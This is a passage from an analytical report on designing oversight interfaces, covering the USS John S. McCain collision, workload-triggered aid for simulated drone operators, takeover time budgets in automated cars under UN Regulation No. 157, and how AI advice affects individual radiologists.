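Levers also solve only part of the problem. They make a mismatch between the throttles harder to miss, but the accident began when someone transferred the steering by mistake. The NTSB addressed that separately in its recommendations, announced in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, which cover the use of computer-assisted modes as well as throttle procedures, training and rest.

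The Navy also wanted bridges to be more alike. Shipbuilders had strongly influenced their design because no Navy specification covered it. Rear Admiral Lorin Selby, the Navy's chief engineer, complained that a sailor might have to hunt for the ship's heading on every new screen. However, the Navy aimed to make bridges alike within a class of ships, and Galinis said his office was not then trying to do so across the fleet. The lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate had come on loan from the USS Antietam, a cruiser, and making all destroyers alike would not remove the differences between the two types of ship.

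### Habits from another ship

The case for one layout rests partly on habit. With practice, an operator reaches for a control without searching for it. On a different layout, the same movement may operate something else, and the operator is most likely to make that movement out of habit when there is no time to think. A completely unfamiliar console may be safer in this respect than one that looks familiar but works differently, because the operator has to stop and look.

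The loaned sailors seem to fit this account. The Navy's report, quoted by WBGO (2017), noted "significant differences" between the steering controls of their old ship and those of the McCain. According to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision* (2018), Singapore's investigators concluded that nobody had compensated for the differences and that poor familiarity with the controls "may have contributed".

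There is little evidence that old habits caused the error. None of the NTSB's 27 conclusions describes a sailor reaching for a control where it would have been on the Antietam. The lee helmsman had already been on the McCain for about 12 weeks. The helmsman misunderstood the emergency button, though he had joined the Navy only that February and had not come from the Antietam. Ignorance of the system explains the mistakes of all these people, whereas habits from the Antietam could explain the mistakes of only two. Fitts and Jones provide much better evidence for habit transfer, since their pilots knew how to fly and still grabbed the wrong lever.

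### Confusion about modes

Mode confusion occurs when an action's effect depends on the system's state and the operator is wrong about that state. The McCain collision offers clearer evidence of this. The officer of the deck skipped the button that would have restored control because she believed the ship was in a mode it had already left. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* attributes the uncontrolled turn to confusion about "who had control of what".

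The crew had to keep track of which station controlled steering, the port throttle and the starboard throttle. Each could be at the helm or the lee helm, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 arrangements. The two manual modes double that to 16, without counting the other steering stations or whether the throttles were linked. The commander wanted only one of the eight arrangements, with steering at the helm and both throttles at the lee helm.

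A common layout does not by itself prevent mode confusion. If every ship in the Navy had used the McCain's console, the loaned sailors would have known it better, but any station could still have taken over the steering without warning, and every ship would have had the same fault. Such faults should be fixed before a console is standardised, by reducing the number of modes, making the current one obvious, and requiring both stations to confirm a transfer.

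### Screens that colleagues can read

Operators also need to read one another's screens. A supervisor may have to spot a mistake from across the room, and a relief operator may have to take over in the middle of a problem. Both are harder if each person has moved the controls or changed what the colours mean. A personal layout may help its owner work faster, but it may also slow down everyone who has to check that person's work.

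The McCain collision shows that colleagues can miss an error even when the display is easy for them to read. When NTSB investigators visited a similarly equipped destroyer, they could see the propeller displays from almost anywhere on the bridge. On the McCain, nobody noticed that the throttles were mismatched for more than a minute, because the bridge team was not checking how the lee helmsman carried out his orders. A second person also helps little if both people lack the same knowledge. The boatswain's mate, who was involved in the transfer, had come from the same ship as the lee helmsman and was also new to the system.

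### Which settings can stay personal

The trouble on the McCain came from controls that the crew could reconfigure during a watch and from differences between ships. No sailor had a personal screen layout. The closest thing to a personal setting was the commander's preference for backup manual mode, which he applied to a console that other people had to operate. The accident is therefore good evidence against letting one person's preference change how shared controls work, but it provides little evidence about settings that affect only the person who chooses them.

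The argument from habit could even favour individualised design, because habit requires only that each operator's controls stay the same from one workstation to the next. If a sailor's layout moved with them from the Antietam to the McCain, they would find each control in its usual place. Such a profile could not reproduce a control that the new ship lacked, and it would not help with physical levers. Its main weakness is that colleagues would face a different screen whenever someone else took the station, while shared use requires the same layout for everyone.

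The case for one layout is therefore strongest where operators hand over to each other, move between workstations or step in during an emergency. It is weaker for someone who always reviews an AI system's outputs alone at the same desk, although a substitute would face an unfamiliar layout if that reviewer fell ill.

Seat height, screen brightness and text size can stay adjustable because they do not change what a control does, where it is in relation to the others or which mode the system is in. Sailors of different heights can adjust the seat and still find the throttle in the same place. These settings do need limits, since very large text can push a warning off the screen, and a display dimmed for one person may be unreadable to a colleague standing behind them.

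An alert threshold is harder to classify because it changes what the absence of an alert means, even though it moves nothing on the screen and so looks like a matter of personal comfort. Suppose one operator sets an AI checking tool to alert at a 5% chance of error and another sets it to 20%. If the first takes over the second's station without noticing the setting, an output with a 15% chance of error will raise no alert, and the first operator may assume it is safe. A personal threshold therefore needs to be visible to whoever takes over, or to change when the operator does.

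## Drone operators helped at personal or at group workload limits

Before the McCain collision, the commander saw his helmsman struggling and gave part of the work to a colleague. An adaptive interface can do something similar automatically by estimating the operator's workload and giving help when it is too high. The designer has to decide where to set the limit and whether it should be the same for everyone.

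In *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task Using Psychophysiologically Determined Adaptive Aiding* (2007), Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell compared personal and group workload limits for helping operators of simulated drones. An artificial neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, used the operators' physiological signals to classify their mental workload as high or low while they worked, and high workload triggered help. Wilson and Russell set the difficulty level behind the trigger separately for each operator and at the group's mean. Operators performed better with this help than without it, and they improved more with the personal levels.

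The experiment also included help at random times. Help can make a task easier whenever it comes, so operators might have done better even if the computer's readings were worthless. Workload-based help improved performance significantly more than random help, which suggests the timing mattered.

### From a brain signal to help and back

A system of this kind typically uses an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp, and may add measurements of the heart and eyes. Before the real work, the operator does an easy and a hard version of the task, and the network learns how the signals differ between the two.

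During the work, the network processes a few seconds of signal at a time and estimates how closely they resemble the hard version. If the estimate is above a limit, the system helps, for example by slowing the arrival of new tasks or taking one over.

Deciding when to withdraw the help is difficult because the help lowers the workload. If the system stops helping as soon as the estimated workload falls below the limit, the workload may rise again and trigger more help, so that the operator's job changes every few seconds. A designer can prevent this by withdrawing help at a lower limit than the one that triggers it, or by keeping it on for a minimum time. Either method leaves some operators with help they no longer need.

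### Two things that can be personal

Suppose three operators become overloaded at four, six and eight drones. If help starts at the group mean of six, the first operator gets no help with five drones despite being overloaded, while the third gets unneeded help with seven. Personal limits would correct both mistakes, but would make little difference if all three operators became overloaded at about six.

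The classifier, the part that recognises high workload, can also be personal or shared. Wilson and Russell compared personal and group difficulty levels but not personal and shared classifiers, so their result cannot show how much a personal classifier contributes.

The effect of using a personal rather than a group workload limit is hard to isolate. If a classifier learns to recognise high workload from signals recorded at the chosen difficulty level, changing the level also changes the classifier. If operators then work at that level, their task changes too, and people have more room to improve on a task that overloads them. A cleaner experiment would keep the task the same and test all four combinations of personal and group limits with personal and group classifiers.

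*Estimating distribution shifts for predicting cross-subject generalization in electroencephalography-based mental workload assessment* describes workload models as usually specific to one person and inaccurate for others. Differences in anatomy and surroundings are among the main reasons. With current methods, an organisation that uses EEG will therefore probably have to train the classifier on each operator, whether it sets personal or group workload limits.

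### Working memory as a guide to the limit

Measuring each operator's workload limit takes time, so a short test of a lasting ability that predicts this limit would be useful. Working memory, the capacity to hold and use information for a short time, is an obvious candidate because operators have to keep track of several drones.

In *Team performance in networked supervisory control of unmanned air vehicles* (McKendrick, Shaw and colleagues, 2014), pairs of people did a simulated air defence task at two levels of load, with an automated decision aid at three levels of reliability. According to the Human-Automation Interaction Lab at George Mason University, working memory strongly predicted performance, and the pair's average memory for spatial information was the best predictor. In a related analysis of people supervising several drones, working memory also changed how much heavy load and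 poor messages affected them. Other studies of automation have not always found a clear link with working memory.

A test that predicts performance does not necessarily predict when someone needs help. An operator with a poor memory may need help earlier, or may find it harder to keep track of what the automation has taken over. To choose a limit from a memory test, a designer would need to know how scores relate to the limits that work best.

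The correlation between test scores and operators' best limits would have to be strong. At a correlation of 0.5, the test would leave 75% of the variance in those limits unexplained, and the typical error would be only about 13% smaller than if everyone had the group limit. The test could provide a starting value for a new operator, but observations of that person at work would soon be more useful.

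### Signals that change from day to day

A personal limit also depends on a reliable workload reading. *Retrospective on the First Passive Brain-Computer Interface Competition on Cross-Session Workload Estimation* warns that one person's EEG can change a lot between days and even within a day. Yet the vast majority of studies of these interfaces recorded people on a single day. In terms of the variance rule, much of the variation lies within each person, so one day's recording is a weak basis for a personal setting.

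A neural network can classify an operator's state very accurately within one day but become less accurate on data from another day. Wilson and Russell recognised this problem and co-wrote a later Air Force report on it, *The Effects of Day-to-Day Variability of Physiological Data* (Christensen, Estepp and colleagues, 2013).

*Artificial Neural Network classification of operator workload* likewise reports very good results when little time passes between training and testing. Networks trained on all available recordings, whenever they were made, averaged 73%. One difficulty is that a network may learn from eye blinks or muscle tension that happen to be present during training but not later.

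Accuracy of 73% would produce many false triggers if overload were rare. Suppose an operator is overloaded 10% of the time and the network recognises both states correctly 73% of the time. Out of 1,000 readings, 100 come during overload, and 73 of those trigger help. Of the other 900, 243 also trigger help. Only 23% of the triggers (73 out of 316) would come when the operator needed help. The system could wait for several high readings in a row, but this would delay help and would not remove an error caused by muscle tension that lasts for minutes.

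Retraining the network before every shift would reduce the drift but would take time for practice tasks. Refitting the sensors may contribute little to the drift. In *Electrode replacement does not affect classification accuracy in dual-session use*, Estepp and Christensen (2015) tested the effect of replacing the electrodes between two sessions and found no effect on accuracy. Changes in the person are therefore a more likely cause.

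Despite the drift, researchers continue to build such systems. *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System* (2025) describes one for pilot training. Errors matter less in training than in live oversight, since a wrong reading may only make an exercise too easy or too hard.

A system can also use the operator's performance instead of brain signals to decide when to help. In a simulation of supervising several uninhabited vehicles, one version helped only when the operator's detection of changes fell below a threshold. It improved detection and reduced workload more than constant help did. This approach avoids collecting brain data from employees, which the law may restrict, but the operator has to perform badly before help arrives. The system must also be able to detect what the operator missed, which in AI oversight would usually require planting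 known errors.

### When operators choose their own level of help

Operators could instead ask for help when they want it. This would remove the need for sensors and avoid the false triggers, but it works only if operators can judge what they need.

In *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018) examined this with psychology students. They gave 303 students a questionnaire about attentional control, the ability to focus and switch attention, and selected those with low or high scores. The selected students had to distinguish short flashes of a line from longer ones, and short tones from longer ones. A computer program also judged each flash and tone, with 90% accuracy.

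In the first experiment, 36 students could choose between four levels of help and switch as often as they liked:

| Level | How student and program shared the decision |
|---|---|
| 1 | The student decided alone |
| 2 | The student answered, saw the program's answer and could then change their own |
| 3 | Level 2 for signals on the left, level 4 for signals on the right |
| 4 | The program answered and the student had three seconds to veto it |

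Students with low attentional control spent 44% of their time at level 4 and 14% at level 1, while those with high attentional control spent 29% at level 4 and 30% at level 1. Thropp and colleagues conclude that people with low attentional control prefer more automation, but the evidence is weak because the overall pattern of choices did not differ significantly between the groups. Hardly anyone used level 3, perhaps because dividing the work by side took extra effort.

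In the second experiment, Thropp and colleagues assigned 32 other students to level 2 or level 4 and did not let them switch. They used d′, a score that is zero for guessing and rises with accuracy, to measure how well the students told the signals apart. Students averaged 2.27 at level 4 and 1.77 at level 2.

Level 4 was better overall, and its advantage did not depend significantly on attentional control. There was no clear sign that the two groups needed different levels, though they may have preferred different ones. However, with only eight students in each combination of group and level, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. On the single tasks, students with low attentional control rated level 4 as less demanding, and those with high attentional control rated level 2 as less demanding. This slightly favours matching the level to the operator's attentional control,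 but the differences were small and not statistically reliable.

Thropp and colleagues also report that students performed better with a fixed level than with a free choice. However, this compares two separate experiments, and the researchers did not randomly assign students between them. The scores also aren't equivalent, because the averages from the first experiment include answers that students gave without the program's help, while those from the second include only final answers with help. The safer conclusion is that how much control people want can differ from how much they need.

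The result also depends on how accurate the program was. A program that correctly classifies 90% of both targets and non-targets has a d′ of about 2.56. The students at level 4 averaged less than that, so on average they would have done better by never using the veto. More automation helped because the program was better at the task than many of the people checking it. That is a poor model for AI oversight, where the operator is there to catch the system's errors.

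### Changes that operators can predict

Automatic help can become a burden if it changes the screen. Öberg (2026) studied this for industrial control rooms, with oil and gas as the main example, in *When Interfaces Adapt*, a master's thesis at the University of Gothenburg. Öberg interviewed eight people and calls them all operators in the abstract, but the participant list includes only one operator and one operator leader, both from the pulp and paper industry. The other six designed, managed or researched industrial systems.

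The operator had learned where everything was on the screen and expected a changing layout to add work and slow the search for faults. The operator leader compared a changing layout to someone moving the folders on a computer desktop. Both were more positive about help with alarms and faults. The operator liked the idea of an alarm screen that stays in one place but changes its content to suggest actions and show what fixed the same problem before.

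From the interviews and a literature review, Öberg derived six design principles:

- Keep the layout stable, and let adaptive content appear only in fixed areas.
- Reserve colour and emphasis for deviations, and make AI suggestions easy to tell from system alarms.
- Leave alarm lists where they are, and add likely causes, remedies and past cases.
- Gather scattered information, including slow changes that one shift must pass on to the next.
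- Adapt less when time is short or the system is uncertain.
- Explain each change, and let the operator override it.

The interface changes mainly in response to the state of the plant. Öberg wants it to stay consistent across operators and shifts, so it is closer to a standardised design with changing content than to an individualised one. The principles restrict how automatic help may change the screen, but they do not specify whether that help should start at a personal or a group workload limit.

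Six designers tried three of the principles in a one-hour online workshop. They had ten minutes to read the principles and sketch a screen for separating oil from water. Four worked mainly from the alarm principle and two combined all three. They found the principles clear, although several said time was short. The workshop shows that designers can understand and use some of the principles, but whether the resulting screens help operators is untested, since no operator used one and Öberg's own examples were static pictures.

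The advice to adapt less when time is short seems to conflict with workload-based help, which arrives when the operator is busiest. An AI specialist interviewed by Öberg warned that an adaptive feature gives people one more thing to follow while the process keeps moving. The conflict is smaller if the help removes work without moving any controls, for example by slowing the flow of routine cases. A system that takes over a task must clearly show that it has done so, or the operator may lose track of who controls what, as the McCain's crew did.

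The operator can also share in deciding when the system helps. Öberg cites a scheme by Lavie and Meyer with two intermediate steps between manual control and full adaptation. The system either offers several options for the operator to choose from or proposes a single action for the operator to approve or reject. Requiring approval prevents surprises, but it gives the operator another request to answer when they have the least attention to spare. An operator could avoid this by deciding during a quiet period which tasks the system may take over under heavy load, and what it should do if a request for approval goes unanswered.

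## How long drivers need to take back control from an automated car

Some automated cars drive themselves on motorways while the person behind the wheel reads or watches a film. When the car meets something it cannot handle, such as missing lane markings, it asks the driver to take over. This takeover request is a small oversight interface, often just a sound and a message. Its most important setting is the time budget, which is how long the driver has to respond. Slow drivers may crash if the budget is too short. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) warn that drivers may treat the request as a false alarm if the budget is too long.

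Most designs give every driver the same amount of time to take back control. Experiments commonly use seven seconds, and Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers ten, according to Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*.

### How long drivers take

Most early experiments put drivers under time pressure. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied handovers with no emergency, such as leaving a motorway. Twenty-six people used an automated car in a simulator, either watching the system or reading a newspaper until it prompted them to take over. According to Eureka Magazine's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, the drivers were aged 20 to 52, travelled at a simulated 70 mph, and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. Drivers responded more slowly, and their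 times varied more, when they had been reading the newspaper.

Eriksson and Stanton objected that researchers had begun to design handovers around means and medians alone. A car that allows only the median time allows too little for half of all takeovers. They wanted manufacturers to accommodate differences between drivers and variation in the same driver from one occasion to the next.

Nothing forced the drivers in their experiment to hurry, so the slowest time does not show that anybody needed 25 seconds. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) also found, across 129 studies with 4,556 participants, that drivers take longer when they have more time. They may check the mirrors or adjust the seat first. Takeover time therefore depends on motivation as well as ability, so a designer cannot measure it once, as they could arm length.

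Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had a mean of 2.72. (Liang and colleagues describe these as 520 takeovers, but each figure is the mean or median of a group, so individual times must vary more.) Comparisons within the same study show what moved the average:

| Change in conditions | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | 1.35 seconds slower |
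| Driver holds a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Driver's eyes are closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Other traffic is present | 0.49 seconds slower |
| Driver looks at a task without holding anything | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Driver can anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds faster |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual request alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

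The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of request come from five or fewer studies each.

Nearly every factor in the table could change for the same driver within an hour. Age, the one lasting personal trait that Zhang and colleagues examined, had no consistent effect, even though some studies compared people of about 20 with people of about 70. This favours adjusting the time budget to the situation before adjusting it to the driver. However, it is weak evidence about whether to adjust it to the driver, because group averages hide differences between drivers of the same age.

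Takeover times also varied more in conditions where drivers were slower on average, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation. If a designer adds the same two-second margin to every average, more drivers will therefore tend to take over too late in the slower conditions.

### The ten-second rule

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets international rules for automated lane keeping systems, which can drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that have a barrier between directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. It calls the takeover request a transition demand. Every driver gets the same sequence:

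1. The car keeps driving and shuts off films or other entertainment on its own displays.
2. Within four seconds, it makes the demand more insistent.
3. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no earlier than ten seconds after the demand started. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a stop, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. If it can, it moves to a safer place such as the hard shoulder.

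After a severe failure, the car may start this manoeuvre immediately.

For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the demand to take over has to come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver never responds. At a steady 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at the normal limit takes another nine seconds and 163 metres, so the demand has to come at least 524 metres ahead. For an unplanned event, the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem.

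In a typical experiment, a driver who does nothing hits an obstacle after seven seconds, whereas under the regulation the car starts slowing to a stop after ten. Stopping on a motorway can also be dangerous, but a driver who is one second late can still take over during the manoeuvre.

The ten-second minimum is in the version of the regulation that took effect in January 2023. The United Nations treaty record lists further amendments up to January 2026. A 2025 proposal covers lane changes and the system's status after an engine start (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2025). Another, which went forward for a vote in June 2026, would exempt lane keeping systems approved under new rules for automated driving systems (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2026). Countries adopted those rules in June 2026 and expect them to take effect in January 2027 (The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving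 cars*). Neither proposal's summary mentions a change to the ten-second minimum.

### How many drivers would be late

The share of late drivers depends on the whole distribution of takeover times. Suppose the times are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve and the times themselves have a long tail of slow responses. Zhang and colleagues found that this shape fits the averages of their studies better than an ordinary bell curve. Applying it to individual drivers is an assumption, although Liang and colleagues' review also says that takeover times typically have a slow tail.

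If the times have mean m and standard deviation s, then:

σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²)

median = m / √(1 + s²/m²)

95th percentile = median × e^(1.645σ)

share late at limit L = 1 − Φ(ln(L / median) / σ)

Here σ measures the spread of the logarithms, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value.

*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* reports a mean of 3.12 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.62 for 30 people in a simulator. Politis and colleagues (2018), whom Zhang and colleagues cite, gave drivers a 60-second countdown and found a mean of 19.8 seconds and a standard deviation of 9.3. The formulas give:

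| Time allowed | 30 simulator drivers | Drivers with a 60-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.1 seconds, 50% late | 17.9 seconds, 50% late |
| 95th percentile | 4.2 seconds, 5% late | 37.4 seconds, 5% late |
| Regulatory minimum, 10 seconds | Almost nobody late | 90% late |

The drivers with the countdown knew they had a minute, and many would presumably have responded faster with less time, so the 90% figure can't be used to predict what would happen under a ten-second limit. A time limit based on observed takeover times can therefore be wrong if the limit itself changes how drivers behave.

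The assumed distribution of takeover times matters most for the slowest drivers. With the full 60 seconds, about 1 in 300 drivers would be late if the times are log-normal, compared with about 1 in 130,000 if they follow an ordinary bell curve. A few dozen participants are too few to show which distribution is right. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who is asleep, and that reported averages leave out participants who never responded. "Almost nobody late" in the table describes alert volunteers, so it does not guarantee safety on the road.

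### Hands on the wheel and readiness to drive

Studies usually measure takeover time up to the driver's first response, but they define that response differently. Some use the moment the hands return to the wheel. Others use the first deliberate input, commonly defined as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake by more than 10%. Liang and colleagues' review uses the second definition, partly because the time drivers take to get into position to drive varies little between situations and may be mostly reflex.

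A driver who makes a deliberate input may still not be able to drive safely. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites research in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing else to prevent a collision. Zhang and colleagues also note that drivers under heavy mental load or time pressure can respond quickly but badly, braking or steering too hard. A short takeover time may therefore be a sign of danger.

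Regulation No. 157 partly accounts for this. When a driver takes hold of the wheel after a transition demand, the car must also confirm that the driver is attentive before it switches the system off. It can check that the driver is looking at the road or mirrors, or that the driver's head is turned towards the driving task. This is a better test than touch alone, but a driver can look at the road for a moment without understanding what the nearby cars are about to do. The percentiles above also measure first responses, so a safe time budget must also include time to understand the situation and complete the manoeuvre.

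### A time limit predicted for each driver

Liang and colleagues (2025) propose adding this extra time, which they call the takeover buffer, to a prediction of how long the driver will take to respond. They tested 57 drivers in a simulator at 100 km/h. Each driver did a memory task, took back control seven seconds before reaching a crash site and changed lanes to avoid it. The drivers repeated this nine times with different traffic and memory tasks, and nobody had an accident. After each takeover, they said how much more or less time they would have liked.

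The resulting rule adds 6.35 seconds to predicted takeover times of up to three seconds and 5.30 seconds to longer ones. Liang and colleagues found that the rule's time budgets were closer to the drivers' stated preferences than a fixed seven-second budget, with an average error 13% smaller.

That is a weak test of individual limits. Drivers generally wanted more than seven seconds, so a fixed limit of nine or ten seconds might also have done better, but the researchers did not compare the rule with a longer fixed limit. They also took the two buffer lengths from the same 57 drivers whose preferences they used to check the rule, and none of those drivers experienced an adaptive budget.

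The finding that drivers with buffers of five to six seconds drove best has another problem. Every driver had seven seconds to take over, so only those who responded within one or two seconds had five or six left. The result may only mean that drivers who respond quickly also drive better. An experiment would have to give slower drivers more time to test whether it helps them.

The rule also needs an accurate prediction of who will take over successfully. *Highly automated driving* (2025) made this prediction from tests of attention and related mental abilities, taken outside the simulator. The best model classified 70.8% of cases correctly but identified only 60.4% of the failures. A car that used this model to decide which drivers get extra time would miss about 40% of those who needed it.

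*Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* (2026) sorted reaction times into classes using the driver's awareness of the situation, age, gender and driving experience, the traffic scenario and the secondary task. The best model classified 81.8% of cases correctly on a separate test set. That equals 9 out of 11, and the other models' accuracies are also multiples of one eleventh, so the test set was probably very small. If it contained 11 cases, the true accuracy could plausibly lie between about 48% and 98%.

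A separate test set may also contain takeovers by drivers whose other takeovers are in the training data. The model can learn those drivers' habits and so perform better on the test than it would with new drivers. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* that prediction methods still account poorly for individual differences in experience, mental ability and physiological response.

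By the variance rule, personal limits help only if the same drivers are mostly the ones who are late. If every driver has an independent 5% chance of being late on each occasion, a personal limit helps nobody, even though 64% of drivers will be late at least once in 20 takeovers. The distributions in the worked example do not separate differences between drivers from variation within each driver. Personal limits are also difficult to set because, as Zhang and colleagues found, drivers tend to be slowest at their first takeover, when the car has no record of them.

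### Monitoring the driver before a request

A car can also help keep the driver ready throughout the journey. Under Regulation No. 157, it must detect at least two signs of availability within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a conscious movement of the head or body, or use of the controls. Otherwise, it warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it demands a takeover. The thresholds are the same for everyone, but the warning depends on the driver's state, much as the help for drone operators depends on their workload.

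Checking that the driver is awake deals with some of the extreme cases that a longer time limit handles badly, because the car can respond to a sleeping driver before it needs them to take over. But the check is slow, and up to 45 seconds may pass after a driver falls asleep before the car demands a takeover. A person absorbed in a phone can also pass the check, because they still blink and move. The car can shut off its own screen during a transition demand, but it cannot remove a phone or newspaper from the driver's hands. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not use handheld devices if urgent takeovers are possible, and suggest a mounted display as a safer option.

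### Planned and sudden handovers

For a planned handover, such as at a motorway exit, a generous time limit for everyone has little downside. The exit is known well in advance, and with ten more seconds of notice the driver loses only ten seconds of reading. Predicting how long each driver needs could save a fast driver some of that time, but a wrong prediction could leave a slow driver with too little time to take back control.

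The main objection to giving drivers long notice is that it makes them less attentive. Liang and colleagues' review reports that takeovers improve as drivers get more time, then get worse when the time becomes unnecessarily long. In one experiment cited in their simulator paper, drivers paid more attention to their other task when a two-stage warning had a nine-second interval than when it had a seven-second one. This is a reason to follow an early notice with a more insistent demand, which does not require a different time limit for each driver.

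In a sudden handover, the car cannot give the driver more time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars that issued takeover requests only about half a second before leaving their lane, far below the 2.72-second average in Zhang and colleagues' review. Correctly predicting that a driver needs four seconds would not help in that situation. Liang and colleagues therefore limit their adaptive time budgets mainly to situations that are not time-critical, where the car could also give all drivers the same generous limit.

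The remaining options are a driver who is already watching the road or a car that can deal with the danger itself. Regulation No. 157 requires the car to brake hard or swerve without waiting for the driver when a collision is imminent, which it defines as one that braking at less than 5 metres per second squared cannot prevent. For a car travelling at 130 km/h towards a stationary obstacle, that point comes about 130 metres away, or 3.6 seconds before impact.

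The same distinction applies to other AI systems. If a system can pause safely while it waits for an answer, its designer can give all operators the same deadline, long enough for the slow ones. If waiting would cause harm within seconds, the system needs to respond safely on its own or have an operator who is already paying attention.

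## AI advice tailored to the doctor or decision-maker who receives it

An AI adviser, such as a program that reads chest X-rays, leaves the decision to a person. Its designer chooses whether that person sees a recommendation, an explanation, both or neither, and whether any advice appears before or after the person has formed a view. In most advisory tools, these choices are the same for every user and every case.

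Tailoring AI advice makes sense if users differ in what helps them and the designer can find out what helps each one. It also has to work better than a well-designed tool that treats everyone alike, and few experiments have made that comparison.

### Radiologists who gain and radiologists who lose

Researchers have long disagreed about whether AI helps inexperienced doctors more than experienced ones. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians’ Performance*, a 2021 review of studies on chest scans, found evidence for both views.

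Later studies left the question open. In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, 111 radiologists scored an average of 597 on 50 X-rays without AI and 619 on another 50 with it. Junior doctors gained 20 points, intermediate doctors 25 and senior doctors 17. Everyone read the AI-assisted cases second, so practice or easier cases may explain part of the gain. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, the least experienced radiologists improved most, but the total gain was only seven correct diagnoses out of 240 and was not statistically significant.

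Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists who looked for 15 kinds of finding on chest X-rays, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. The AI tool showed a probability for each finding. Of the radiologists, 107 read 30 cases with the tool and 30 others without it, while 33 read the same 60 cases with and without it. All the radiologists estimated probabilities on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured how far these were from the reference values.

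Averaged over all findings, the tool's effect ranged from reducing a radiologist's error by 1.4 points to increasing it by 1.3. Errors without the tool ranged from about 6 to 14 points. On the single question of whether an X-ray was abnormal, the effect ranged from reducing error by 5.6 points to increasing it by 8.9.

Some of this spread is chance, so Yu and colleagues pulled each radiologist's result towards the group mean before comparing the half who benefited most with the rest. The first half improved by an average of 0.47 points and the second half got worse by 0.36. The average benefit was close to zero because these gains and losses largely cancelled out.

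The radiologists' backgrounds did not predict who would gain from AI assistance. Yu and colleagues combined years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools in one model. Radiologists predicted to benefit more gained 0.07 points, while those predicted to benefit less gained 0.09.

Radiologists' skill did not predict how much they benefited from AI either. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on the same cases, each extra point of unassisted error appeared to add about 0.3 points of benefit. The link was no longer significant when they used separate cases. Using the same cases is misleading because a radiologist who does badly partly through bad luck will probably do better on the next reading, with or without AI. A hospital could make the same mistake if it tested its staff once, gave the AI tool to the lowest scorers and credited the tool with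 their improvement.

The AI's accuracy on the case mattered much more. When the AI's predicted probability was within 20 points of the reference value, radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, their error grew by 16.8 points, but this group had only 371 readings, compared with 176,130 in the most accurate group. Like the findings on takeover times in automated cars, this favours adjusting to the situation before the person.

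Yu and colleagues tested one AI model that showed only probabilities, so the gains and losses may differ with newer tools. Their design also could not show whether radiologists got better at using the advice over time.

### What it takes to measure one doctor's benefit

Yu and colleagues recommend measuring each radiologist's response to the AI on representative cases before deciding who should receive it. The variance rule suggests this would take many cases, because each radiologist's benefit is the difference between two averages.

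Suppose a radiologist reads n cases, half with AI and half without, and the error on a single case has variance S. The estimated benefit then has variance

S/(n/2) + S/(n/2) = 4S/n

whereas an estimate of the radiologist's skill from n unassisted cases has variance S/n. Radiologists also differ less in benefit than in skill. In Yu and colleagues' data, the middle half of radiologists covered a range of 0.80 points for benefit and 1.95 points for unassisted error, so the variance in benefit was about a sixth as large.

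Because of these two factors, a personal estimate of benefit needs about 24 times as many cases as a personal estimate of skill before it is more accurate than the group average. If ten cases were enough for skill, benefit would take about 240. The multiple is rough because chance affects both ranges, and it would be lower if doctors read the same cases with and without AI. Still, 30 cases with AI and 30 without are probably too few to decide whether a particular doctor should have the tool.

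### Personality as a guide to reliance

A questionnaire would take much less effort than hundreds of test cases. In *Individual Characteristics and Operator Dependence Behaviors in Human-Automation Interaction*, Hidalgo, Schuler and Yang (2024) looked for traits that predict how people depend on automation. They gave 52 university students questionnaires covering 28 aspects of personality, decision-making and attitudes. The students then used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while also checking photographs for people, who counted as threats. An imperfect automated aid announced "safe" or "danger". Students had to leave the joystick task to look at the photographs, which gave them a reason to rely on the aid.

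The main results concern "blind reliance", which means carrying on without checking when the aid raises no alarm. If the researchers recorded it as a proportion, each extra point on the questionnaire scales went with the following differences:

| Trait | Difference in blind reliance per scale point | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take risks | 2.1 percentage points lower | 0.012 |
| Tendency to avoid decisions | 4.5 percentage points lower | 0.014 |
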